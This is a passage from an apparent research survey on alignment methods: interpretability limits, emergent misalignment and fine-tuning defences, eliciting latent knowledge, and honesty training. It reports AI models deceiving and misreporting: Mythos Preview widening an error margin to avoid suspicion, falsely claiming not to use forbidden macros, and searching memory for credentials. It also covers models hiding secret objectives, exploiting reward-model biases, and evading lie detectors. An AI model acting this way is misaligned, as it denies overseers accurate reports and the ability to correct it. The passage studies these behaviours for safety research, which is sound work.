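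Even a correctly labelled feature does not reveal what the model intends. When Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials, a feature for unsafe code was active. Amplifying this feature made the model refuse to continue, so its activity could indicate either caution or bad intent. A verbalizer may also miss information that the model cannot put into words, such as a backdoor's trigger.

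Some of the interpretability evidence repeats what the model has already written. In one incident, Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to a problem and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for avoiding suspicion were active, but the model had also written in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone reading that reasoning could have caught the behavior.

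Defenders can reply that an internal tool doesn't have to find every deception, only some that other methods miss. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later assessment, argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down. In one possible example, Mythos Preview used macros that the task had forbidden, then added a variable to its script claiming that it had not. Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but the descriptions referred to misleading one. The false claim was already visible in the script, so the descriptions mainly added a likely motive. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning caused the behaviour.

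The reply justifies using such tools to find leads, but not to clear a model. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden objective, and a tool flags 15% of those models and 1% of the others. A flag raises the probability of a hidden objective from 1% to about 13%, which is a good reason to investigate. If the tool doesn't flag the model, the probability falls only to about 0.9%.

The value of the check also depends on how independent it is. According to the critique of the Opus 4.8 assessment, evaluators from the same family of models may agree because they share assumptions. The same concern applies to natural language autoencoders, since the verbalizer for a Claude model is a copy of that model, another Claude model wrote its first training examples, and Claude models graded many of the results. Anthropic also built the tools and trained the models, so most of the evidence comes from a company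 with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic has released its code and autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test the method, but they cannot repeat the readings of Claude without access to its activations.

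## Correcting unwanted generalization during fine-tuning

Developers can also use interpretability tools during fine-tuning to try to stop a model from learning a fault, rather than looking for the fault in the finished model.

Fine-tuning data often fits more than one rule. Suppose an airline fine-tunes a chatbot on 500 replies to customers who wanted refunds for flights the airline had cancelled. The chatbot could learn to grant refunds for cancelled flights, or to grant refunds to anyone who asks. Both rules give the right reply in all 500 cases, so they have the same training error. But only the second rule would grant a refund to a customer who asks for one after oversleeping and missing her plane.

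In a more alarming case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the data presented the same code as teaching material, so insecure code alone can't be the cause. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly.

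The usual explanation is that this data also fits two rules. The model could learn to write insecure code, or to act like a character who means harm, which produces insecure code too. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, write the model's answers as a sum over the characters p that it can play:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, p) · P(p | prompt).

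If a malicious character gives harmful answers 80% of the time, and fine-tuning raises the weight on that character from 0.1% to 30% for every prompt, its harmful answers rise from 0.08% to 24% of all answers, even on subjects the fine-tuning data never covered.

Narrow training doesn't always cause emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly at large sizes. But *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) cites experiments that produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, so the training recipe probably matters as well as the model.

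### Finding the character in the activations

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the character. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They steered the model with each feature, adjusting the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

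The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misaligned answers.

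Steering a model after fine-tuning sometimes repairs only part of the damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model towards honesty raised the honesty score to 74.6%, well above the original, but only reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to 20.8%.

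### Changing activations during training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It removes an unwanted concept while the model learns.

1. Find a direction v, of length 1, that represents the concept. Casademunt and colleagues used either principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder to get candidates. Someone then has to identify the unwanted ones.
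2. During fine-tuning, replace each activation h at the chosen layers with h − (h·v)v. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).
3. Compute the error and update the weights with that component missing. Strengthening the concept no longer lowers the error, so training has little reason to do it.
4. Stop the replacement when training ends, and use the new weights normally.

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in the same year, does the opposite. They compute a steering vector e, which they call a persona vector, from a model's answers to the same questions under an "evil" and a "helpful" system prompt. They add αe to the activations during fine-tuning and stop afterwards. If fitting the data requires five more units of "evil" and the vector already adds five, the weights don't need to change to add them.

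Kaczér and colleagues found that preventative steering worked very well against emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning and kept answers coherent. However, it made models worse at learning the narrow task when that task was harmful. In reinforcement learning, it could stop them from learning a task at all, possibly because the model learns from its own answers, and a model steered towards "evil" may rarely give one that earns a reward.

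A third approach penalises the features themselves. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected 20 sparse autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and repair misalignment. For features that rise with misalignment, they added the penalty

λ Σ max(0, z_k − z_k,original)²

to the training error, where z_k is a feature's activity in the model being trained and z_k,original is its activity in a frozen copy. A mirror-image term covers features that fall. Across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by 4.14%. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because their activity had changed, worked less well or not at all.

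### Finding the direction in the weight update

All these methods require knowing what to look for. GRASP, a method from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, instead finds the direction from the changes fine-tuning made to the weights. It applies to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix fixed and trains a small update ΔW to add to it.

The developer first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way. Singular value decomposition then splits each ΔW into a sum of simple parts σuvᵀ, where v is a pattern that the part responds to, u is the pattern it writes, and σ is its strength. GRASP takes the strongest part, discards the fine-tuned model, and starts again from the original. At every step of the second run, it replaces the gradient G with

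G − ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ,

which removes the push along that part and leaves the rest.

If every example pushes towards the unwanted character in the same way while the tasks vary, the character should be the strongest part of the change made by fine-tuning. Suppose each of 100 examples pushes one unit towards the character and two units along one of 25 task directions, with four examples per direction. The pushes add up to 100 units towards the character but only eight along each task direction.

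GRASP also preserves what the original model already represented along that direction and prevents only new reliance on it. CAFT makes the model learn without the concept altogether, which could hurt performance if the task needs some of it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on the task of writing insecure code, which the original model did 39.9% of the time.

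| Method | Misaligned answers | Task performance | Share of task gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% | 100% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% | 83% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% | 88% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6% | 78.8% | 72% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 93.6% | 99% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 86.2% | 86% |
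| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 92.3% | 97% |

(A pass is one run through the training data. The last column compares each gain over 39.9% with that of ordinary fine-tuning.)

GRASP is ahead, but on misalignment it leads the better version of CAFT by only half a percentage point, or four answers in 800. The CAFT figures also appear to come from the original experiments, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers, which makes a large difference. With those answers included, ordinary fine-tuning scores 59.1% and GRASP still scores zero.

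The second experiment gave less support to the argument against removing the concept, because removing it did not harm the task. In a small chat model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. The model's score for following the training style was 2.28 out of 5, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Removing GRASP's direction from the activations during training, as CAFT does, left 1.3% of answers misaligned but raised the style score to 2.85.

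The third used financial advice from Reddit, chosen so that 70% of it leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's rate of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. The substance of the model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning. Both scores were below the original model's 1.69, so a developer who wanted good financial advice should not have used this data.

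### Three conditions for success

These methods can work only if someone finds the right concept, a few directions capture it, and the intended task doesn't require it.

Wang and colleagues knew which misbehaviour they were trying to explain. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. This ranking narrows the search, but someone still has to recognise which of the 100 features matter. GRASP, which finds a direction without labels, has a related difficulty. If the intended lesson is itself a uniform style, such as always answering in French, that lesson could be the strongest part of the update. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues rule this out by assuming a varied task, and they suggest inspecting the direction before removing it.

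There is good evidence that a few directions produce much of the unwanted generalization. The 20 features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected using financial advice also worked in the other domains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a small set of directions before anyone had made a misaligned model, and compared their effects with those of random directions. In GRASP's medical experiment, the strongest component accounted for about 60% of the variance in the weight update.

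A single direction doesn't fully account for emergent misalignment, though. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that some features become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating them can realign the models. In *BLOCK-EM*, blocking more features worked better, and misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes over the data, even with a strong penalty. Their first 20 features evidently didn't cover everything that can produce the behaviour.

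It is hard to judge whether the task needs the concept when the task is to give bad advice, since few developers would mind losing that skill. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed better tests in *Inoculation Adapters*, where the model should learn one general trait but not another. For example, they translated dangerous advice about extreme sports into French, and the model had to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Such tests also expose methods that succeed only by preventing the model from learning much. Averaged over nine of these tests, their implementation of CAFT gave a worse trade-off between teaching the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one than the best methods did, although the uncertainty was large.

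### Better data and different prompts

Developers can often get similar results without looking inside the model. The simplest remedy is to train less. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping early prevented misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

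Training on good data also helps correct misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used a similar amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% of answers were misaligned, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code.

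Kaczér and colleagues mixed good examples into the bad data from the start, and chose them with the score

(L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L is a model's average error in predicting the example's answer and ε is a small constant. A high score picks out answers that an aligned model finds natural and misaligned models don't. After they filtered out refusals, which had made the models less coherent, this gave the best overall results of the methods they compared, including preventative steering. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead mixed in a model's reports about itself. On GPT-4.1, this worked better than ordinary good data, though at the highest dose it added 50% more examples.

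Developers can also change the training prompt. In inoculation prompting, they instruct the model to show the unwanted trait, for example by calling it "a malicious, evil assistant", and drop the instruction after training. Because the instruction already elicits the trait, training does less to make it part of the model's ordinary behaviour, much as in preventative steering. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of two papers with that title, researchers trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model later kept nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. Riché and colleagues cite a result in which the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning on production tasks.

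But the model still learns the trait. The other paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the trait back. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), diluting bad data and training on good data afterwards can similarly leave a model that passes general tests but is still misaligned in contexts that resemble the original data. GRASP's score of zero comes from general questions, so it doesn't rule out this kind of misalignment. Inoculation prompting also needs a prompt that can bring out the trait. When there was no such prompt, preventative steering and CAFT did better.

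It is unclear how much interpretability adds. *BLOCK-EM* balanced safety and task performance better than inoculation prompting and preventative steering, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not compare it with adding good data. Kaczér and colleagues favoured selected data but did not test CAFT or feature penalties. Riché and colleagues got their best results by training a removable set of weights to carry the unwanted trait, which does not require interpreting the model. These studies mostly tested the methods as alternatives rather than together, so it is also unclear whether blocking features would still help a developer who had already improved the data.

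### Using one tool to correct and to check

The toxic persona feature might be more useful as a warning. Wang and colleagues found that it became more active when just 5% of the training data was bad, but their behavioural tests detected misalignment only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored 0% on their main misalignment test.

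A developer might want to use such a feature both to correct the model and to check it afterwards, but training directly on an interpretability signal can make it less informative. Suppose one in five fine-tuned models is misaligned, and a feature is high in 90% of those and in 5% of the others. A low reading then reduces the probability of misalignment from 20% to about 2.6%. If training with a penalty on the feature makes it low in 95% of all models, misaligned or not, a low reading leaves the probability at 20%.

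In GRASP's medical experiment, the blocked part's average share of the weight update, measured by size, fell from 0.72 to 0.015. This confirms that the intervention worked as intended, but not that it kept the model aligned, because the share would have been small even if the model had remained misaligned. With the labelled direction, misalignment did return on the second pass while the block was still in place.

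It is safer to correct unwanted generalization with one measure and check the result with others that were not used in training and are unlikely to miss the same problems, such as behavioural tests on new prompts. Anthropic followed part of this approach with Mythos Preview, monitoring features during training but not training on them.

Developers can also use the signal to find bad data, as Anthropic's researchers did when they traced answers in the wrong language to malformed examples. Barez and colleagues describe how persona vectors can flag such data before fine-tuning. People can then judge the flagged examples themselves, and the model never trains against the reading. If developers keep filtering until the reading looks good, some of the problem returns, because they have selected the data for a low reading. Barez and colleagues recommend a cycle of monitoring, intervening and testing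 again, but they know of no published system that runs the whole cycle at scale.

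## Whether honesty training makes latent knowledge easier to elicit

Developers could train a model to report its knowledge instead of reading that knowledge from its activations. Such training has led models to report planted faults and to state facts they had learned to suppress. Nobody has shown that it also works on questions whose answers people cannot check, where latent knowledge would be most useful.

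### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras. The model may then represent that something has gone badly wrong, even though the footage looks fine.

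The forum post *core assumptions of elk* quotes the report's SmartVault example, in which an AI system protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system's plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan that seems to keep the diamond safe might involve replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera.

Suppose the developers add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond safe?", and train it on cases where they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues explain that this training could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the model internally represents, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence.

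| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief took it, and the camera works | Empty stand | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief took it and hacked the camera | Diamond | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. So it cannot tell whether the diamond is safe or the camera has been hacked to make it look safe, even if the rest of the model can.

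The case for honesty training has three steps:

1. Developers reward honest answers to questions they can check.
2. The model learns to report its beliefs.
3. It goes on reporting its beliefs when nobody can check them.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. On questions that people can check, both reporters give the right answer and earn the same reward, so we can't tell from a perfect score on those questions what the model will say about the hacked camera.

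### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give exact definitions of honesty and truthfulness. Let Y be the thing in question, such as whether the diamond is safe. An answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if, for every other possible answer ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o),

where o is what the model observes and Pr_A is the probability according to the model's own picture of the world. An honest answer is thus the model's best guess. A model that puts the chance of theft at 40% is honest if it says "safe", which may not be all that the guards would want to know.

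Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats a mistaken call, he is honest but not truthful, because he lacks the information to know the call is wrong. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly thinks they took bribes, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest but wrong, in his case because he misunderstood the information he had.

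Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent's honest answers match the true answers if the agent is sufficiently capable and its observations are enough to determine those answers. A perfect picture of the world would give the true answer a probability of 1, but the agent's best guess would still be right if a slightly inaccurate picture gave that answer only 0.9.

The proof relies on earlier work showing that an agent that adapts well enough to any change in its environment must have learned how that environment works. The proof also assumes that the agent's answers affect only its reward, and that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. A very advanced model might break the second assumption by representing the world in terms that don't match any human question.

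If developers could always recognise a true answer, rewarding truth would give a model a reason to be honest, because its best guess would be the answer most likely to earn the reward. But developers sometimes misjudge which answers are true.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Suppose a person who trusts the camera marks 1,000 answers about the diamond, and in 20 of these cases a thief has hacked the camera. The human simulator gets full marks, while the direct translator loses 20. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in general, if the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible in training is dishonest. They call such an agent an "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator need not be human. Random mistakes are less harmful because a model can't learn to exploit them.

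Now suppose that none of the 1,000 cases involves a hacked camera, so the evaluator marks every answer correctly and both reporters get full marks. The impossibility theorem shows that even this perfect feedback does not guarantee honesty. The training method may still produce the evaluation simulator if it does not distinguish between agents that do equally well on the training data and the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside that data.

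This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If two agents behave identically in training, no one can tell them apart by watching only that behavior, and the theorem shows only that dishonesty may result. It leaves at least three possibilities open.

Training may favour the direct translator even though both reporters score equally. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, and a direct translator doesn't need to work out what a judge would think. But a language model has already learned a lot about how people think, and translating its internal representations may be harder than predicting a judge. The evidence is mixed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some but not all of its errors.

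Developers could also use feedback that depends on more than the model's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a source. The two reporters give the same answers in training but compute them differently, so a tool that reads activations might tell them apart. Progress on interpretability could therefore help with honesty in a way that more behavioural data could not.

Finally, developers could improve the evaluator. The theorem applies only if the evaluator is wrong in some situation, and better sensors or checking would leave fewer such situations.

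### Admitting a planted fault

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to admit small mistakes. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two conversations, one where the model answers correctly and one where it answers incorrectly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

The test was very different. The researchers gave the model tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, with instructions to pursue a secret objective and keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to arrange travel for a conference while booking only American Airlines flights, even though they were far more expensive. Ordinary GPT-4.1 never admitted to a secret objective when questioned afterwards. The fine-tuned model almost always did, and it claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases where there was none. Its F1 score, which combines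 the share of objectives admitted with the share of admissions that were correct, was 0.98 out of 1. When questioned further, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

The secret objective was written in the prompt, however, so the model only had to repeat it. Confessing also meant disobeying the order to keep quiet, and the training had made the model less obedient in general. When instructions from the developer and the user conflicted, it followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that reduced obedience explains most of the effect, but they recommend tests in which honesty doesn't require disobedience. After the training, the model was still as likely to carry out the secret objective.

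One of their control experiments separates honesty from truthfulness. They collected difficult questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer. One version of the training taught the model to call that answer false, which is correct but contradicts what the model believes. The other taught it to call the answer true, which is incorrect but matches its belief. Training on the truth almost eliminated the later confessions, while training on the model's beliefs restored many of them, but not all.

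This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn to report its beliefs, rather than just learning which answers people mark as correct. It also shows a risk in step 1 of the argument. If developers reward the right answer when the model believes something else, they may teach it to ignore its beliefs.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. They rewarded the confession's honesty independently of task performance, so that admitting a fault would not reduce the model's reward. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. But this method and Li and colleagues' method both change the weights the model uses for ordinary work, so they may also change how it does that work.

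Dietz and colleagues avoid this by training a removable set of weights that stays off while the model answers a user. They then switch the weights on, and the model reviews its answer and marks it pass or fail. They tested the method on an open copy of the model from the 2025 auditing game. This model exploits invented biases of reward models and denies doing so.

| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
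|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without the new weights | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with the new weights | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The average was also 96.0% when the training data left out reward hacking, sycophancy and two related topics, so the model did not need examples of the fault it later reported.

The more informative comparison is with ordinary Llama, which had no information about the invented biases and could judge only from the text. Even the 24-point gap between the two models may not be entirely due to hidden knowledge, because ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer. The written reviews are stronger evidence, because in many of them the model named the bias it had exploited, which an outsider would have no way of knowing. For example, it wrote that its reward model gives higher scores to answers that mention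 a country's population.

But a model that remembers the list of biases can find one by rereading its answer, without knowing why it wrote that answer. The best version did reprocess the whole conversation with the new weights active. When the new weights instead used the activations the original model had computed, the average fell to between 84.8% and 87.3%.

Dietz and colleagues tried to estimate how much of a review comes from self-knowledge. They gave a smaller model answers paired with the wrong instructions, so that an answer written under a biased instruction appeared with a neutral instruction. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points when the model had trained on its own answers, and by 4.5 points when it had trained on another model's. Memory of its own intentions cannot explain the 4.5-point drop, so they attribute the remaining 4.7 points of the larger drop to self-knowledge.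 The estimate is rough because the wrong instructions may not have the same effect in both cases.

The test also used equal numbers of biased and clean answers. If only one answer in 100 were biased, about five out of six flags would be false alarms at the same error rates.

Anthropic's *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) offers the most varied comparison, with five settings in which models say things they seem to know are false. The researchers did not let any method use examples from the tests. They trained models on unrelated conversations, such as one in which a car-repair assistant has been told to play down faults and admits this when asked. This training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

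Planted goals were the hardest case. On the original auditing-game model, honesty training reached 36% and prompting alone reached 10%. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how well the model knows its own goal, so they can't say what the highest possible score is.

The same uncertainty affects many experiments with planted faults. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, reports that researchers often can't verify that trained model organisms believe the opposite of what they say. If a model has no accurate belief about its fault, honesty training cannot bring one out, so a failure is weak evidence about how well the training works. A success can also mislead if the model has only learned that investigators expect a confession.

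### Stating a suppressed fact

When a question is factual, researchers can often check more directly that the model knows the answer. In one of the Anthropic settings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the user asks neutrally, but wrongly when the user seems to want the answer for a harmful purpose. The researchers kept only questions that showed this pattern, so the model's honesty rate started at zero. Honesty training and an honesty prompt together raised it to around 80%.

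In another setting, they trained Claude to solve mathematics problems well only when the prompt contained a password. The same combination recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance without the password. It is less clear that the locked model was lying. When it wrote the user's next message in these conversations, the imagined user rejected 77% of wrong solutions but also 40% of correct ones.

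In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied open models from Chinese developers, which already conceal knowledge, instead of planting secrets in a model. These models often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or make false statements about them, but they occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such subjects and kept the 100 that drew the least accurate answers. They used 10 for tuning and 90 for testing, with more than 1,500 facts to look for.

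Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26% of the facts over ten attempts at each question. After honesty training on unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. It could not have learned these facts from the training data, so the knowledge must already have been in the model.

It is less clear that the model had learned to be honest. Training on Alpaca, which contains ordinary chat conversations, also made the models more truthful, though honesty data worked better. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also helped, as did dropping the chat format and having the model continue plain text. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of these methods work by disrupting the censorship. But training on the same chat questions with answers from DeepSeek, another censored model, made honesty worse. In the Anthropic study, honesty data clearly outperformed code, web text and ordinary instruction data,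 so disruption seems unlikely to explain the whole gain there.

An auditor who wants the facts may not need to know why a method made a model more truthful, but the reason matters for predicting what the model will say elsewhere. If the model has learned to report its beliefs, it should be more honest in general, but if it has only lost one habit of suppression, it may still be dishonest about everything else. None of the methods eliminated false statements. The researchers chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, and they tested only prompting methods on the largest models.

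### Reporting what no human can verify

None of these experiments tests the case that motivated the problem, in which people don't know the right answer. No experiment can test it directly, because researchers need the right answer to score the model. They can imitate it by hiding the answer from whoever supplies the training signal.

In the closest of these tests, Wang and colleagues trained Claude to obey instructions written in a simple letter-shifting cipher and to deny that it had received any. Honesty training on data unrelated to ciphers, combined with prompting, brought the rate of honest answers to around 80%. In one answer, the model correctly reported that its coded instruction was to "treat each moment like high drama", so it was not simply reporting what someone unable to read the cipher would conclude. But anyone with the key can check the answer, and the instruction is easy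 to understand once decoded.

Most of the other tests don't separate the two reporters. A human simulator that imitated a well-informed person would also state the facts about Tiananmen Square. To tell the reporters apart, researchers need questions the evaluator would get wrong. For example, they could train a model to be honest about code whose bugs a junior reviewer can find, then ask it about bugs that the reviewer would miss but the experimenters know about. Only the direct translator would report these bugs. Mallen and colleagues came close to this design with their quirky models, training on easy questions and testing on hard ones, but they were testing probes rather than honesty training.

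Dietz and colleagues found that their reviewers generally did well on kinds of misconduct missing from the training data, but were very bad at recognising statistics the model had made up. The researchers suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. If so, the model has no latent knowledge that the number is false, and honesty training would not protect the people who rely on it.

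Harris and colleagues try to influence step 3 of the argument directly. They add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. When the model is in use, they describe a better evaluator than any used in training, hoping the model will answer to that evaluator's standard.

In their arithmetic test, Qwen2.5-7B has to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition is right. Catching a wrong answer always earns a reward of 1. Wrongly agreeing with the user earns s, which varies between 0.5 and 1.5, and a label in the prompt states s as a percentage of "suggestibility". After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, below the lowest training value of 33%. The model was then right 73.8% of the time on average, compared with 51.5% after training without labels and 48.4% after training with shuffled labels. It learned to follow the label in six of the nine runs and remained sycophantic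 in the other three.

However, about half of the training prompts had s below 1, so training already rewarded the model for catching errors on those prompts. The model could identify them from the label. The test shows that a model can extend this pattern to a stricter evaluator, but not that it can report something no evaluator has ever rewarded.

The second test is more demanding, because every article in the training data was politically biased. When the researchers described the evaluator as unbiased, 64.8% of the model's paired answers were even-handed, compared with 49.8% after ordinary training on the same data. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the description recovered a little under half of the loss from ordinary training.

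Neither test involves latent knowledge that people can't check, and Harris and colleagues present the tests only as first demonstrations. They also object to their own method on the grounds that a model may learn what its real evaluators are like and give little weight to the description of an ideal evaluator.

### Whether probes benefit too

If honesty training makes a model's representation of the truth more prominent, a probe should find that representation more easily. But the training may change only what the model says, and not its representations. A probe would then work no better than before, and honesty training would be a substitute for probing, as truthful explanations appear to be for white-box tools in Pando.

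Researchers could test this by running a probe on the same questions before and after honesty training. The main results of these studies don't include that comparison. Instead, they compare probes with other methods, and the probes usually do worse. Dietz and colleagues trained both removable weights and probes to detect misconduct in Qwen3-14B. On subjects missing from the training data, the probes were right 81.0% of the time and the removable weights 90.6%. In the Anthropic comparison, truth probes and honesty steering both did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. Honesty steering also did badly in AuditBench.

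When Wang and colleagues prompted the models to say whether statements were false, the models separated lies from honest answers with an average AUROC of 0.82 before honesty training and 0.88 after it. The benefit depended partly on how closely the training resembled the task. Training on confessions about harmful instructions did most to make answers honest, while training on confessions about earlier lies did most to improve lie detection.

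Results were similar for the censored models. Asking a model to judge its own answer, presented as another model's, worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Honesty training improved these judgments in the smaller Qwen3 model but not in the larger one. Probes that Casademunt and colleagues trained on unrelated facts did nearly as well as asking the smaller model but less well than asking the larger one. The probes worked without any honesty training, so knowledge that a model has learned to suppress can remain readable. However, the researchers excluded answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, which made the task easier for every method.

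Training a detector directly on lies has been less successful. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors did barely better than models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often beat them.

A developer might also use a lie detector to reward honesty during training. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and the impossibility theorem both give a reason to do this, because a detector that reads activations could provide feedback that behaviour alone cannot. But *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method. So this feedback gets around the theorem only if being honest is easier for the model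 than evading the detector.

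## Critiques, stronger evaluators and reward models

Another response to the impossibility theorem is to improve the evaluator, for example by showing people a critique, a model's written account of what is wrong with an answer, before they judge it. The hoped-for help goes one way, from oversight to reward learning. It requires that critiques improve people's judgments, that better judgments produce a better reward model, and that a better reward model produces a better-behaved policy (the model that the rewards train).

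The most direct test would be to train one policy on judgments people made with critiques and another on judgments they made without them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, call this the ideal experiment, but it was too expensive for them. They tested the first link in the chain and assumed the others would hold. Other studies also test only part of the chain.

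### Random and systematic errors

Most reward models that give a single score learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry loss, which Wu (2025) describes in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

which is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. If many people compare the same two answers and a share p of them prefer A, the average loss is lowest when r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For p = 90%, the difference is 2.2 points.

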